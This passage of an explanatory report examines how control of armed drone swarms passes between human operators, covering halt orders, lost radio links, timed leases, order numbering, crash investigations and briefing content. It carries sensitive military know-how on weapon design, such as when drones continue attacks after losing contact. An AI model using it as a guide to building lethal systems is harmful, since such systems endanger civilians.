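False halts also become more common as more people are able to halt an attack. If each station independently halts 2 per cent of attacks by mistake, two stations will interrupt about 4 per cent and ten stations about 18 per cent. An enemy who learned to imitate the halt message could interrupt every attack. A rule that "anyone" can halt an attack should therefore cover only stations that belong to the mission and can prove their identity to the drone.

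In Grosh and Goodrich's simulated swarms, members ignored about two-thirds of the suggestions to visit a site but always obeyed an order to abandon one. Each operator could give that order only once per run. Grosh and Goodrich did not test other limits, so their results don't show whether one order per operator is too few.

A fixed quota on halts seems wrong for real attacks, because the second danger may be as real as the first. It would be better for each halt to stop only one attack and leave the other drones working. The officer with engagement authority could then look at the evidence and approve the attack again within seconds. When the swarm is protecting troops in contact with the enemy, the commander could allow only people who know where those troops are to halt an attack.

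### The abort call in close air support

The nearest established practice is close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops, and it strictly limits who may direct an attack. NATO's *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022) defines a joint terminal attack controller as a certified person who directs the aircraft. A forward observer may be just as close to the target and can call for artillery fire and pass on information, but is not considered qualified to control an air attack. According to a U.S. Marine Corps training handout, the ground commander at the lowest level decides whether to use air support, unless a higher commander retains that decision.

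The U.S. Marine Corps' *Close Air Support* manual has a separate section on procedures for stopping an attack. A controller who has cleared an aircraft to attack can call an abort, and a pilot who sees something wrong can decide not to release the weapon. A forward observer who spots a danger can warn the controller.

This is a good precedent for limiting who may start an attack, but a weaker one for letting anyone stop it. The controller works for the commander whose troops need the support, and so has strong reason to weigh the danger of stopping. A drone operator several kilometres away may not know that those troops exist. But an attack drone has no pilot on board to hold fire at the last moment, which is a reason to accept halt orders from more people.

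Crewed aircraft and one-way attack drones also differ in when an abort can happen. With a crewed aircraft, most chances to abort come before it releases the weapon. The US military's *Joint Publication 3-09.3* added a discussion of aborts after launch when it replaced its 2009 edition. A one-way attack drone is itself the weapon, so every halt in flight is an abort after launch. The drone may also lack the battery to return, so its crew would need to choose beforehand a place where it could come down without hurting anyone.

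## What happens when orders or radio links are lost during a handover?

A single lost radio message can leave a drone with nobody directing it, or with two people who each think they are in charge. There seems to be no public account of this happening to an armed swarm. The evidence comes from standards for single drones, a laboratory test with one simulated aircraft and a well-known result in computer science. The timings in the examples are illustrative.

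### Three messages that can go missing

Suppose the sergeant passes one of the borrowed drones to the second vehicle at 1:00. The request, the sergeant's agreement and the drone's confirmations to the two stations can each be lost.

| What fails to arrive | Whose orders the drone accepts | Who believes they have control |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The sergeant's | The sergeant |
| The sergeant's agreement | The sergeant's | Nobody, if the sergeant assumes the transfer worked |
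| The confirmation to the sergeant | The second operator's | Both, if the sergeant assumes the transfer failed |
| The confirmation to the second vehicle | The second operator's | Nobody |
| Both confirmations | The second operator's | The sergeant or nobody, depending on what the sergeant assumes |

A lost request does little harm, because the sergeant is still in control and knows it. If the sergeant agrees to the handover but receives no confirmation, either the agreement or the confirmation may have been lost, and the sergeant's screen looks the same in both cases. The drone may be left without a commander if the sergeant assumes that the transfer worked, or with two if the sergeant assumes that it failed. The only safe course is to keep watching the drone and query it for its current holder.

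In all of these cases, the drone has one record of its holder and rejects orders from other stations. Two people can command it at once only if it accepts orders from both, which may happen when it has no holder. A reviewer's comment in *Multi GCS protocol* points out that a drone in this state accepts orders from any station. If the sergeant releases the drone and the second vehicle's request is then lost, both vehicles can command it, and so can any other station in range.

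Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Application of STANAG-4586 Ed. 4 based Standardization for Up-to-Dated Interoperability* that under Edition 3 of the NATO standard, the two crews needed a separate voice line to check the transfer before, during and after it. Edition 4 added handover messages that the aircraft passes directly from one station to the other. Kim and colleagues expect the simpler procedure to cause fewer errors, which is plausible, but the aircraft can't relay these messages when it loses its link, so crews would do well to keep the voice line.

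### Why one more confirmation is never enough

The sergeant and the second operator can't make certain that they agree on the handover by confirming each other's confirmations, because whoever sends the last message can't know whether it arrived. This is known as the two generals problem.

Two generals camp on opposite hills and will win only if they attack together. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture in the valley between them. One general sends "attack at dawn", but won't move without knowing the message arrived. The other sends back an acknowledgement, but now needs to know the acknowledgement arrived, and so on.

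The proof assumes that some fixed exchange of messages always works, and considers the shortest such exchange. The general who sends the last message can't know whether it arrives, so that general has to attack either way. The other general must therefore attack even if the last message never comes. That makes the last message unnecessary, so a shorter exchange would also work, which contradicts the choice of the shortest one. No finite number of messages over an unreliable link can therefore make both generals certain that the other will attack.

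Crews can usually manage without being certain that a message got through. If a tenth of messages fail independently, five copies of the same message will all fail only once in 100,000 attempts. That calculation doesn't hold under jamming, which can block every copy, just as it can block every retry. The two crews also don't have to act at the same moment, unlike the generals in the two generals problem. It is enough that the drone has one holder and that a crew unsure who holds it sends no attack orders until it hears from the drone.

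### Numbered orders and repeated broadcasts

Sending an order again is safe only if the drone can recognise the repeat. Suppose the second operator tells a drone to fly 200 metres north, hears nothing, and sends the order again. If the drone received the first order and only its acknowledgement was lost, it may fly 400 metres. Similarly, a drone carrying two bombs might drop both if an order to drop one is repeated.

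Numbering the orders keeps a drone from carrying out the same one twice. *Transparent Handover of Automated Drone Missions between Edge-based Control Stations*, by Aslanidis, Koutsoubelias and Lalis, describes an experimental system in which several ground stations take turns running one drone's mission. If the drone receives a request it has already carried out, it sends back the earlier result without repeating the action.

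Each holder's turn with the drone also needs a number. Suppose the sergeant has turn 6, the second vehicle has turn 7, and each order carries the number of the turn in which the operator sent it. At 12:59:58 the sergeant orders an attack on a truck, but a congested relay delays the order until 1:00:05. By then the drone is on turn 7, so it rejects the order, which carries the number 6.

In that case the drone would only have needed to check which station sent the order. But if the sergeant had taken the drone back at 1:00:04, as turn 8, the delayed order would have come from the right station, and the drone could have recognized it as out of date only by its number.

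Turn numbers protect a drone only if it has received notice of the change of holder. They also don't catch orders that are out of date for other reasons, such as the truck driving off and a bus stopping in its place. Attack orders therefore need an expiry time, perhaps 20 seconds after the operator sends them. The drone also has to verify the sender, because an enemy who could forge a very high turn number could lock out every legitimate station.

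Halt orders should usually be exempt from the number check, so that a late halt from the previous operator still works. They should not be exempt when the swarm is protecting troops under fire.

Repeated broadcasts make up for missing confirmations. If a station misses 30 per cent of MAVLink's once-a-second announcements at random, the chance of missing five in a row is about 0.24 per cent, so most confusion over a single drone should last only a second or two.

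A longer silence is hard to interpret because the drone may have crashed, flown behind a hill or changed holder. A display that reads "second vehicle in control, 14 seconds ago" is more useful than one that shows the last known holder as if it were current.

### A timed lease, second by second

Under a timed lease, a station's control of the drones expires after a set period unless the station renews it. Expiry doesn't depend on a message arriving, so a station that stops communicating can't keep control indefinitely.

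Suppose brigade headquarters issues ten-second leases for the whole swarm, and the drones accept orders only from a station with a valid lease. Headquarters renews the sergeant's lease at 1:00:00, so it runs until 1:00:10. At 1:00:01 headquarters loses contact with the sergeant's vehicle. A shell may have destroyed the vehicle, or its link to headquarters may have failed while the sergeant is still directing the drones. Headquarters can't tell which, but must still decide when to give the second vehicle a lease.

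| The second vehicle's lease starts | If a shell destroyed the first vehicle | If only its link to headquarters failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00:05 | Nobody directs the swarm for 4 seconds | The swarm has two holders for 5 seconds |
| 1:00:10 | Nobody directs it for 9 seconds | A clean change if all the clocks agree, or two holders for 1 second if the drones' clocks are a second slow |
| 1:00:12 | Nobody directs it for 11 seconds | No holder for 2 seconds, or for 1 second if the drones' clocks are a second slow |

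Waiting longer before issuing a new lease removes the risk that two operators hold command at once, but it lengthens the time when nobody does. If the leases are numbered, any drone that receives notice of the new lease can immediately reject the sergeant's orders under the old one. The overlap then affects only the drones that haven't received the notice, which are also the hardest to correct.

For most armed swarms, 1:00:12 looks like the best time to start the new lease. Letting the drones circle for a few seconds does little harm, whereas two operators in command at once might send them to attack different targets. Headquarters can start the lease earlier if somebody sees the first vehicle burning.

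Choosing the lease length involves a similar compromise. If the holder tries to renew the lease every two seconds and a fifth of attempts fail at random, a ten-second lease lapses only after five failures in a row, or about once every two hours on average. A four-second lease lapses after two failures in a row, or about once a minute. The shorter lease would reduce the wait after a real loss, but the sergeant would keep losing the swarm to random failures.

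MAVLink has no finished rule for when a station that loses its link should also lose control of the drone. The reviewer in *Multi GCS protocol* suggests letting control lapse in two stages. After a short break in the connection, another station could take over without asking. After a longer break, the drone would have no holder, meaning no station in control. The advantage of the first stage is that the old holder can carry on if the link returns before another station takes over. The second stage would be dangerous for an armed drone if it meant accepting orders from any station. A drone with no holder should instead wait for a takeover by a station on a list its crew prepared before the mission.

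NATO's Edition 4 also includes a timer with the opposite effect. According to Kim and colleagues, it can stop another station from taking control for a set period after a lost link if the aircraft is in the middle of something important, such as keeping a laser on a target after releasing a guided weapon. A new operator who turned the aircraft away could send the weapon off target. The design therefore deliberately allows a period without a commander. It would be a poor design if the timer also blocked an order to steer the weapon away from people who had just walked into view.

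### Catching up from a log

A station that takes over after a lost link may not know what the previous station ordered. In their experimental system, Aslanidis and colleagues address this with a replicated order log, a numbered record that every station copies.

All the stations run the same mission program, but only one, the "master", communicates with the drone. The master logs each request and the drone's reply, and passes the log around the other stations in a ring. The other stations feed the recorded replies into their own copies of the program, which brings them to the same point in the mission without sending anything to the drone. When the drone chooses a new master, it notifies the old one and then accepts requests only from the new one. The old master sends the last part of the log to the new master, which replays it and continues the mission.

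Aslanidis and colleagues tested handovers with two laptops, a small onboard computer and a simulated autopilot that visited 25 points and took a picture at each. The handover delay ranged from almost nothing, when there was little data to send, to about 0.9 seconds with a two-megabyte log.

They also give a formula for the longest delay. If sending a log of size *s* between stations takes *T*(*s*), then:

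longest delay ≈ *T*(0) + *h* × *T*(*f* + *e*) + connection time

Here *h* is the number of steps around the ring from the old master to the new one, *f* is the size the log reaches before the master sends it out, and *e* is the size of the largest single entry. With the test's network speed, a two-megabyte log limit and one-megabyte pictures, each step takes about 0.98 seconds, so five steps take nearly five seconds. If the master sends the log after every request, each step takes about 0.34 seconds and five take 1.7. Frequent updates are better because they shorten each step, and they did not noticeably slow the mission.

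The method has two weaknesses for a military handover. It relies on the old master to send the last part of the log, which a destroyed vehicle can't do, though keeping a copy of the log on the drone would help. It also requires a program that always makes the same decision from the same information. Human operators don't, so replaying the sergeant's orders wouldn't show the second operator what the sergeant was about to do.

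### What the drone does in the meantime

If no station can reach a drone, it has to follow instructions that its crew gave it earlier. There are four main possibilities.

| Response | When it works well | What can go wrong during a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the task | The task needs no further decisions, such as photographing a road | The drone carries on with a plan that both operators have dropped |
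| Loiter | The break is likely to be short | The drone uses up its battery, perhaps inside the jammed area |
| Return | The break is long or the battery is low | The drone flies to a station that has moved, or leads the enemy to it |
| Accept a standby station | The holder is out of action but another station is in range | The new operator knows too little about the mission |

Crews can combine these responses. A drone might loiter for 30 seconds while accepting a takeover from a listed standby station, then fly back to the last place where it had a good link, and then return to base. The battery limits how long the drone can wait. With six minutes of power left and a four-minute flight home, it can loiter for at most two minutes, and less if it needs a reserve.

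The drone should update its return destination when control changes, since it may still be set to the first station. It also has to monitor the signal from its current holder, not from any station. When the links overlap, the sergeant's station may keep transmitting after the second vehicle has taken over and then failed. If the drone counts the sergeant's signal as contact, it will never start its lost-link routine.

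### When only part of the swarm loses contact

Responses that suit a single drone can make things worse when eight of 24 drones lose contact. If all eight fly home, they leave a gap in the search, may cross the paths of the other sixteen, and may remove relays that kept some of the sixteen in contact. If all eight continue, they could be following the old plan while the others work to a new one.

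The most important factor is whether the eight drones can still communicate with the rest of the swarm. If they can, a neighbour can relay the holder's orders, and they have no reason to go home. A drone should therefore start its lost-link routine only when it has no route to its holder, direct or relayed.

If the eight drones are completely cut off, neither group can tell whether the other has crashed or is merely out of contact. If the new operator immediately gives the missing drones' targets to the remaining sixteen, two drones could attack the same target, because the eight may still be on their way. The second attack could come after rescuers had arrived. Assigning targets on a timed lease would avoid this. If a drone must drop its target after 60 seconds without contact, the operator can safely reassign that target after about 65.

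The isolated group also shouldn't change holder on its own. Distributed databases often allow such a change only in a group with more than half the members, because two groups can't both have a majority. In a swarm of 24, a majority is at least 13 drones, so the sixteen could accept the new station while the eight kept their old holder and started no attacks.

This rule is less convincing for drones than for databases, because a minority of computers can stop and wait, while drones have to keep flying or land. If the second vehicle can reach only the eight drones and they refuse its orders, they might be left with no operator. A better rule would let a listed standby station move such a group or bring it home, but not order it to attack until the swarm is back together.

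### When the officer has already approved an attack

The brigade officer approved the strike on the rocket launcher at 12:55. Suppose the sergeant sends a drone towards the launcher and hands over control at 1:00. If the link fails twenty seconds later, the drone still has the approval in its memory, but the person who selected the target no longer controls the drone.

Making every drone break off its attack when it loses its link would be the cautious choice. The main objection is that an enemy could then protect a launcher with a cheap jammer. Drones may also lose contact without jamming in the last few hundred metres, as they descend behind buildings and hills. If a drone is 15 seconds from a target that its operator has just checked, continuing is much like letting a shell land. If the drone is five minutes away, a crowd could gather round the launcher before it arrives.

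A time limit would distinguish those cases better than a rule based only on the link. For example, the drone could finish an attack if an operator had confirmed the target within the last 20 seconds, and otherwise break off and loiter.

US policy used to address lost communications. Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. If communications degraded or failed, the 2012 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 barred such weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

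That sentence is missing from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier version. The nearest requirement is a more general one that weapons complete an attack within limits on time, area and other conditions that match what the commander and operator intended. If they can't, they must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A drone without a link can't obtain input, so once it is outside those limits it has to stop the attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two versions and noted that the limit on area was new.

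Losing the link doesn't by itself require the drone to stop. The directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and designers have to reduce the chance that failures lead to unintended attacks. But a drone appears to be allowed to continue if it can still hit the right launcher, in the right place and on time.

The directive's definitions keep much of the old rule. A drone designed to choose a new target after losing its link would no longer count as semi-autonomous, so senior officials would usually have to approve it before development and again before use. The same applies to a drone ordered to attack any tank in an area, because specifying a type of target does not count as selecting a target under the directive. There is disagreement about how well these categories fit current weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't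 Need an Overhaul*, argues that they need updating.

The directive's wording may already have changed. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The deadline was 3 September, but no replacement text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the best available guide to the rules in force. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns that a rapid update could weaken testing and human judgement over the use of force.

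The 2023 text has no rule for a change of operator. It requires an attack to match the intentions of "commander and operator", but the sergeant may have meant to destroy the launcher, while the second operator wants only to watch it after the handover. It also does not specify which of them should supply the "additional operator input". The 2012 rule would not have settled this either, because the sergeant was an authorised operator who selected the target before the link failed.

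Crews could close much of this gap before the drone switches operators. The second operator's station could list every approved attack, with its target, area and expiry time, and the operator would accept or cancel each one as part of the handover. If the link failed before the operator answered, the drone would drop any attack it had not begun. An attack already under way would keep its original time limit.

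## What does an incoming operator need to know?

A drone can crash after a handover even when the crews complete every technical step. The drone may switch to the new station, and both crews may receive confirmation, before the new operator understands what the drone is doing. The new station may also send an unintended command because one of its levers or menu settings doesn't match the drone's current state.

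Most of the evidence comes from crashes of large drones, none of which were part of a swarm. Investigators rarely write reports about handovers that go well, so the crashes show how a handover can fail but not how often. The evidence on briefings comes from hospitals, air traffic control and a laboratory study.

### The Nogales crash

On the evening of 24 April 2006, a Predator B, which the US Air Force calls the Reaper, took off from Sierra Vista, Arizona, to watch the southern border for US Customs and Border Protection. The aircraft's manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilots. The fullest account of the flight is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007).

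The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the second. Either console could control the aircraft, so switching control from one to the other was a handover, even though both were in the same room.

Each console had a lever whose function depended on whether the console was controlling flight or the camera. On the flying console, the forward position let fuel into the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the camera console, the middle position locked the camera's iris, and the lever usually stayed there.

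The pilots took turns every couple of hours. One took over at 3:00 a.m. and later described the changeover briefing as normal, with nothing changed. Soon afterwards a screen on the first console went blank and came back frozen, and the pilot decided to fly from the second console. The agent got up and left the room.

The checklist required a pilot in each seat and matching lever positions on the two consoles before the switch. The pilot was in a hurry and didn't use the checklist. Control passed to the second console at 3:32:57, with its lever still in the middle. Four seconds later the console displayed a warning that the engine had stopped.

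Nobody in the room understood what had happened. The alarm sounded the same for every fault, and a technician thought it meant the satellite link had failed. The second console's main display didn't show engine readings, because camera operators don't need them. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but not why, and concluded that this console had frozen too.

The pilot and technician then switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its lost-link routine, climb and fly a set route. Meanwhile, an instructor came in and saw that the levers were in the wrong positions, but by then the crew could no longer control the aircraft. Without engine power, it could not climb, and it glided below the ground antenna's line of sight. It hit a hillside within 100 yards of a house at about 3:50, but nobody was hurt.

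The second console had been working all along. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, the NTSB concluded that a pilot who had recognised the engine failure quickly should have been able to restart the engine. The wrong lever position was a recoverable mistake, but it led to a crash because the pilot and technician misread the aircraft's condition and cut the link to it.

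The NTSB blamed the skipped checklist and the absence of an instructor, whom the border agency required to be in the room. But the pilot had only 27 hours on the Predator B and had not completed the training modules on handovers. Most of the pilot's drone experience was on the older Predator, whose consoles had no such lever to match. Staff had also logged 16 console freezes in less than five months without finding a lasting fix.

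The investigators also found that, before take-off, a different pilot had set the first altitude of the lost-link routine to 9,000 feet. Nobody raised that altitude when the aircraft moved to an area where it was supposed to stay above 14,000 feet. The pilot who lost the aircraft expected it to climb to 15,000 feet. Telling an incoming pilot that "nothing has changed" is therefore useful only if the pilot already knows the settings.

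### Similar mistakes on other drones

General Atomics had seen almost the same failure 21 months earlier. In July 2004 a crew testing its Altair, a close relative of the Predator B, moved control from a faulty console to the one beside it, and the engine stopped. A fuel switch on the second console was apparently in the wrong position. That crew had enough altitude to follow the checklist and restart the engine.

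In *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, Williams (2004) reviewed US military accidents for the Federal Aviation Administration and found several more cases. One Predator crew carried out the handover steps in the wrong order, which turned off the engine and the stabilization system, and the aircraft dived and crashed. A pilot taking over a Hunter, a smaller Army drone, did not notice that a switch on a hand-held control box was in the wrong position.

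In a third case, an order left over in the control station brought down a drone. After a Shadow drone was damaged on landing, its crew ordered it to stop its engine, but its broken antenna didn't receive the order. The order stayed pending in the station because no acknowledgement came back. When the crew took control of a second Shadow as it came in to land, the station sent it the engine stop order, and it crashed.

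This was a stale order from the drone's rightful holder, so checking who sent it would not have helped, but labelling every order with its intended drone would have. Before taking over part of a swarm, a station should also show its operator any unfinished orders and clear them.

*Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) describes handover accidents whose common theme is that the receiving crew did not know how the system was set. Sometimes the outgoing pilot didn't know either. In one case, a maintenance worker had turned off a Hunter's autopilot and forgotten to turn it back on. The first pilot flew by hand and never needed the autopilot, so even an honest briefing would not have revealed that it was off. The second pilot relied on it, failed to notice that the aircraft was descending, and could not save the aircraft.

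Later crashes followed the same pattern. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a Reaper that crashed in Nevada on 5 December 2012 traces the loss to a control station that staff had converted badly from the older Predator, leaving a throttle that could command reverse thrust in flight. Before taking control, the pilot had skipped the checks that would have revealed this. The fault appeared only later, when the pilot turned off an autopilot mode with the throttle less than fully forward, so an uneventful first few minutes did not prove the station was set up correctly.

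Almost three years later, a Reaper's generator failed over the Middle East, and its crew arranged for a closer station to land it. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash, the crew passed on all the required information. The aircraft went into reverse thrust as soon as the new station took over, and fell about 8,000 feet in less than a minute. The new crew asked the old one by text chat to "take it back". The old crew regained control, but the fall had disabled all three flight control units, and they could only steer the aircraft into empty ground.

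The investigators could not interview the receiving crew, so they relied on the aircraft's behaviour and on a chat message in which that crew admitted their throttle settings were wrong. The evidence is still strong, and it shows that a good briefing cannot make up for a badly configured station. It also shows that keeping the first crew connected is only a partial safeguard, since they may regain control of the drone too late.

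The same mismatch can occur when control passes from software to a person. In February 2024 a Reaper pilot turned off the automatic take-off system while the manual throttle was at zero. The engine responded to the manual throttle setting, and the aircraft hit the ground 23 seconds later, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident General Atomics MQ-9A Reaper 13-4231, Sunday 11 February 2024*.

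### Checking the settings before control changes

After Nogales, engineers proposed blocking a transfer between consoles if the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. That would have prevented the Nogales engine failure, but it would have left the pilot at a frozen console a little longer. The block would need to show which lever was wrong so that the pilot could fix it in seconds. When the NTSB wrote its letter, it had not received enough detail to judge the proposal.

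Comparing lever positions would probably not have caught the badly configured throttles of 2012 and 2015, because the same position can mean forward thrust at one station and reverse thrust at another. A better test would compare the orders the levers produce. The new station could send the drone its current orders marked "do not carry out", and the drone could refuse the transfer if those orders would stop its engine or reverse its propeller.

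Williams suggests a "yoked" arrangement, in which the new station copies every setting from the old one, either directly or through the drone. This is faster than matching levers by hand and avoids slips, but it also copies mistakes, such as the Hunter's disabled autopilot or the 9,000-foot altitude at Nogales. If the first console has frozen, as it had at Nogales, it is safer to copy the settings from the drone.

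A wrong throttle setting is probably less dangerous for a small quadcopter that hovers by itself when nobody touches the controls. For a swarm, the height limits, search boundaries, return point and permitted targets matter more. If the second vehicle's station still holds yesterday's search boundary, it could send twelve drones into a neighbouring unit's airspace without anyone touching a joystick.

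### Taking control before understanding the situation

A crew can also lose an aircraft while doing the handover paperwork. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a Reaper crash in Nevada on 7 June 2016. The Reaper was flying at 8,500 feet when the pilot, a qualified instructor with 767 hours on the aircraft, took control from a new station. The minimum altitude in that station's settings menu was 9,000 feet. The two crews had discussed the handover by phone, but no rule required them to mention that setting, and the new crew hadn't noticed it.

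Just over a minute later, as part of the handover checklist, the pilot changed the direction the aircraft would fly if it lost its link. This sent every value in the menu to the aircraft, including the minimum altitude, so it began to climb. The pilot thought the climb was a malfunction and switched to a manual mode, which also turned off stall protection. The pilot then cut the power, went back to the checklist and missed the first stall warnings. The Reaper hit the ground two minutes and 36 seconds after the handover.

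The investigating officer blamed the pilot for putting the checklist ahead of flying the aircraft. That is fair, but the procedure also gave the pilot a list of jobs when the aircraft most needed watching. Crews should do as many of these jobs as possible during the monitoring step, while the first crew is still flying. In a swarm, a menu that sends all its values at once could give every drone the same wrong height limit.

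An incoming crew may also misunderstand a fault it inherits. In July 2022 a Reaper developed control problems shortly after a handover, and the mission crew gave it back to the launch crew to land. Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board Report for MQ-9A crash* explains that the launch crew wrongly concluded the engine was stuck at one power setting and shut it down to glide in. Faulty readings then suggested the engine was still running, so the crew tried to climb away for another landing attempt, and the aircraft crashed.

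The published summary does not describe what the two crews told each other. But when a drone is behaving oddly, it helps if the outgoing operator separates what they have seen from what they think is causing it. If they say "the engine reading hasn't moved for five minutes" instead of "the engine is stuck", the incoming operator can more easily consider other explanations.

A crash soon after a handover can have another cause, so timing alone isn't enough to blame the handover. In August 2017 a Predator in Turkey dived 27 seconds after changing crews. Investigators found that an electrical failure had jammed part of its tail, according to Air Force Times' *Electrical failure caused Predator's 2017 crash in Turkey* (2019).

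One way to avoid these problems is to hand over less often. Defence Blog's *Israel's Aeronautics solves the operator shortage problem* reports that the drone maker Aeronautics has shown one operator controlling several of its Orbiter drones from a single station, which the company says reduces handovers. Aeronautics did not disclose how many drones took part. But an operator watching a dozen drones may know less about each one, and will have more to explain to whoever takes over.

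### What a swarm briefing should contain

There seems to be no public standard for briefing the next operator of an armed swarm. The accidents and the problems with tasks and targets described earlier suggest six subjects for the briefing. The table shows what the sergeant with the twelve borrowed drones might tell the operator in the second vehicle just before 1:00.

| Subject | What the sergeant might report | What could happen without it |
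|---|---|---|
| Membership and health | Twelve drones. Number 4 has nine minutes of battery left, and number 9 has no working camera | The new operator sends number 4 on a 15-minute search |
| Current tasks | Seven are searching the east bank, two are relaying the radio signal, two are watching the launcher and number 4 is coming home | The new operator recalls a relay and cuts off the search |
| Pending attacks | The brigade officer approved a strike on the launcher at 12:55. Approval ends at 1:10, and no drone has started its attack | The new operator repeats the attack or does not know it is coming |
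| Limits in force | Stay south of the canal, and make no attacks within 200 metres of the clinic | The drones pursue a truck into another unit's area |
| Civilians and friendly troops | A family was in the farmhouse at 12:50. A platoon will cross the road at 1:05 | The new operator mistakes the platoon for the enemy |
| Lost-link settings | Loiter for 30 seconds, then return to the sergeant's vehicle. Change this to the second vehicle | The drones fly back to a vehicle that has left |

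Pending attacks need the most detail. The incoming operator should be told who identified the target, what they saw and when, and who approved the strike. "Approved" on its own could mean that the brigade officer saw live video of a launcher, or that someone accepted a description of it an hour ago.

The time of a report matters just as much when it concerns people on the ground. A farmhouse that was empty at noon may be occupied now, so the operator should check again if the report is old. Missing information about friendly forces can also be deadly, as in 1994, when US fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters they didn't know were in the area.

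The sergeant should add anything that doesn't fit under these headings, especially doubts and intentions. For example, the sergeant may suspect that the launcher is a decoy, or may have been about to move the search because the east bank is empty.

For a large swarm, a full list of settings would be too long. If each of 24 drones had ten settings and the new operator took two seconds to read each one, checking them would take eight minutes. A more realistic briefing covers only the exceptions, for example by stating that 21 drones have the standard settings and identifying the three that don't. Both stations must then agree on what "standard" means, or the briefing will hide the kind of mismatch that caused the accidents.

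### Can a screen replace a spoken briefing?

Software can show twelve battery levels more accurately than a tired sergeant can recite them, and flag a minimum altitude that nobody thought to mention. But it can show only what somebody has entered or a sensor has measured. In the Hunter case, even a complete display of settings would have helped only if the second pilot had noticed that the autopilot was off.

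Under the FAA's standard procedure for US air traffic controllers, the incoming controller first reads the status displays and watches the traffic. The two controllers then go through a spoken briefing, and the new one takes responsibility only after it ends. The outgoing controller stays long enough to correct omissions and see whether the other needs help. This order suits a drone handover because the incoming operator can use the briefing to ask about anything that looked odd on the screen.

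The best-measured result comes from doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) studied 10,740 admissions to children's wards at nine hospitals. The hospitals introduced training, a written handover document and a fixed order for the spoken briefing, which ended with the incoming doctor summarising what they had heard. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and the spoken briefings took no longer than before.

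The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, with no control group, so other improvements may have contributed to the reduction in errors. However, harm that doctors could not have prevented stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the patients were simply healthier. Since the hospitals introduced everything together, the result doesn't show whether the document or the conversation mattered more. The 23 per cent reduction in hospital errors is also a poor guide to how many drone accidents a similar programme would prevent.

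The summary at the end is still worth copying. If the second operator replies, "Twelve drones, one strike approved, nothing started, and the platoon crosses at 1:05", the sergeant can correct any mistake at once. An "I have read this" button would not show whether the second operator had understood the handover.

A table of important changes may help an incoming operator catch up better than a replay of the last few minutes of the mission. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) found that such a table helped people returning from a break in monitoring a simulated airspace more than a high-speed replay did. An operator can also search a table for what matters instead of watching a whole replay.

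That experiment tested people returning to their own task, who already knew what the airspace had looked like before the break. A new operator doesn't know this, so it would make more sense for a handover to show the current situation first and the recent changes second. Replay might be most useful for answering a single question, such as whether the people near the launcher arrived before or after the officer approved the strike.

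Crews are most tempted to skip all this during short breaks. During a Reaper mission in August 2025, two pilots swapped places so that one could use the toilet. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the aircraft's loss that day notes that the pilots had not specified whether a changeover briefing took place. A fault in the engine's fuel control, not the swap, caused the loss. But if the swap had mattered, investigators would have struggled to establish what the incoming pilot knew.

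### Should pending attacks wait for the new operator?

Suppose the second operator takes over at 1:00 with the strike on the launcher approved but not started. The drones could carry it out automatically or suspend it until the new operator has looked at the target and confirmed the strike. Suspension is the better default, because for a minute or two after a handover, the operator best able to stop a mistaken attack may know the least about it.

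This confirmation doesn't replace the brigade officer's approval. The second operator only checks that the target is the one the officer approved, that it is still there and that no civilians have appeared. If something has changed, the decision goes back to the officer.

Pausing attacks during a handover can be a considerable military disadvantage. Suppose four attacks are waiting, and the new operator checks them one at a time, taking 30 seconds for each. If the targets are mobile launchers that stay in place for ten minutes on average and leave at random moments, the first has about a 5 per cent chance of escaping before its check is finished. The fourth, which waits two minutes, has about an 18 per cent chance. On average, the pause lets roughly one target escape for every two such handovers.

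A delayed handover does even more harm when drones have to arrive together. Suppose twelve drones attack an air defence position that can shoot down four before it has to reload. If they all arrive at once, eight get through. If the handover delays six of them until the defenders have reloaded, only four get through, two from each group. Drones that wait near a target also use up their batteries and may give away the attack.

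Most of this delay is avoidable if the second operator checks the attacks before taking control. During the monitoring step, the operator can watch the video of each target while the sergeant is still in charge, then look again briefly after the switch. The second look is needed because the scene may have changed, but it should take much less than 30 seconds since the operator has already seen each target.

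A drone already close to its target is better left out of the handover. The sergeant can keep control of it until the attack ends and hand over the other eleven in the meantime. This is simpler than asking a new operator to judge a target with ten seconds to go. For the same reason, crews should schedule handovers before or after a coordinated attack.

As with halt orders, drones that are protecting troops under fire may need an exception. The commander could decide before the handover that these drones will continue their attacks, if the new operator has reviewed the attacks and knows where the troops are. If the sergeant's vehicle has been destroyed, nobody can brief the new operator. Attacks that have not begun should then wait until the new operator has checked them, even though this gives the enemy some time.

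Confirmation can also become a formality. An operator who faces ten requests at once while a platoon leader asks for help on the radio may accept them all without looking. Leaving out an "accept all" button would help a little. A better safeguard would be to show the live picture of each target beside the one the officer saw when approving the strike, so the operator can spot a difference without searching.

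## How can a strike be traced to the people who ordered it?

To trace a strike that killed the wrong people, investigators have to reconstruct several decisions, often made by people at different stations. A control log usually shows who had control of the drone when it hit, but that person may have neither approved the attack nor seen anything wrong with it.

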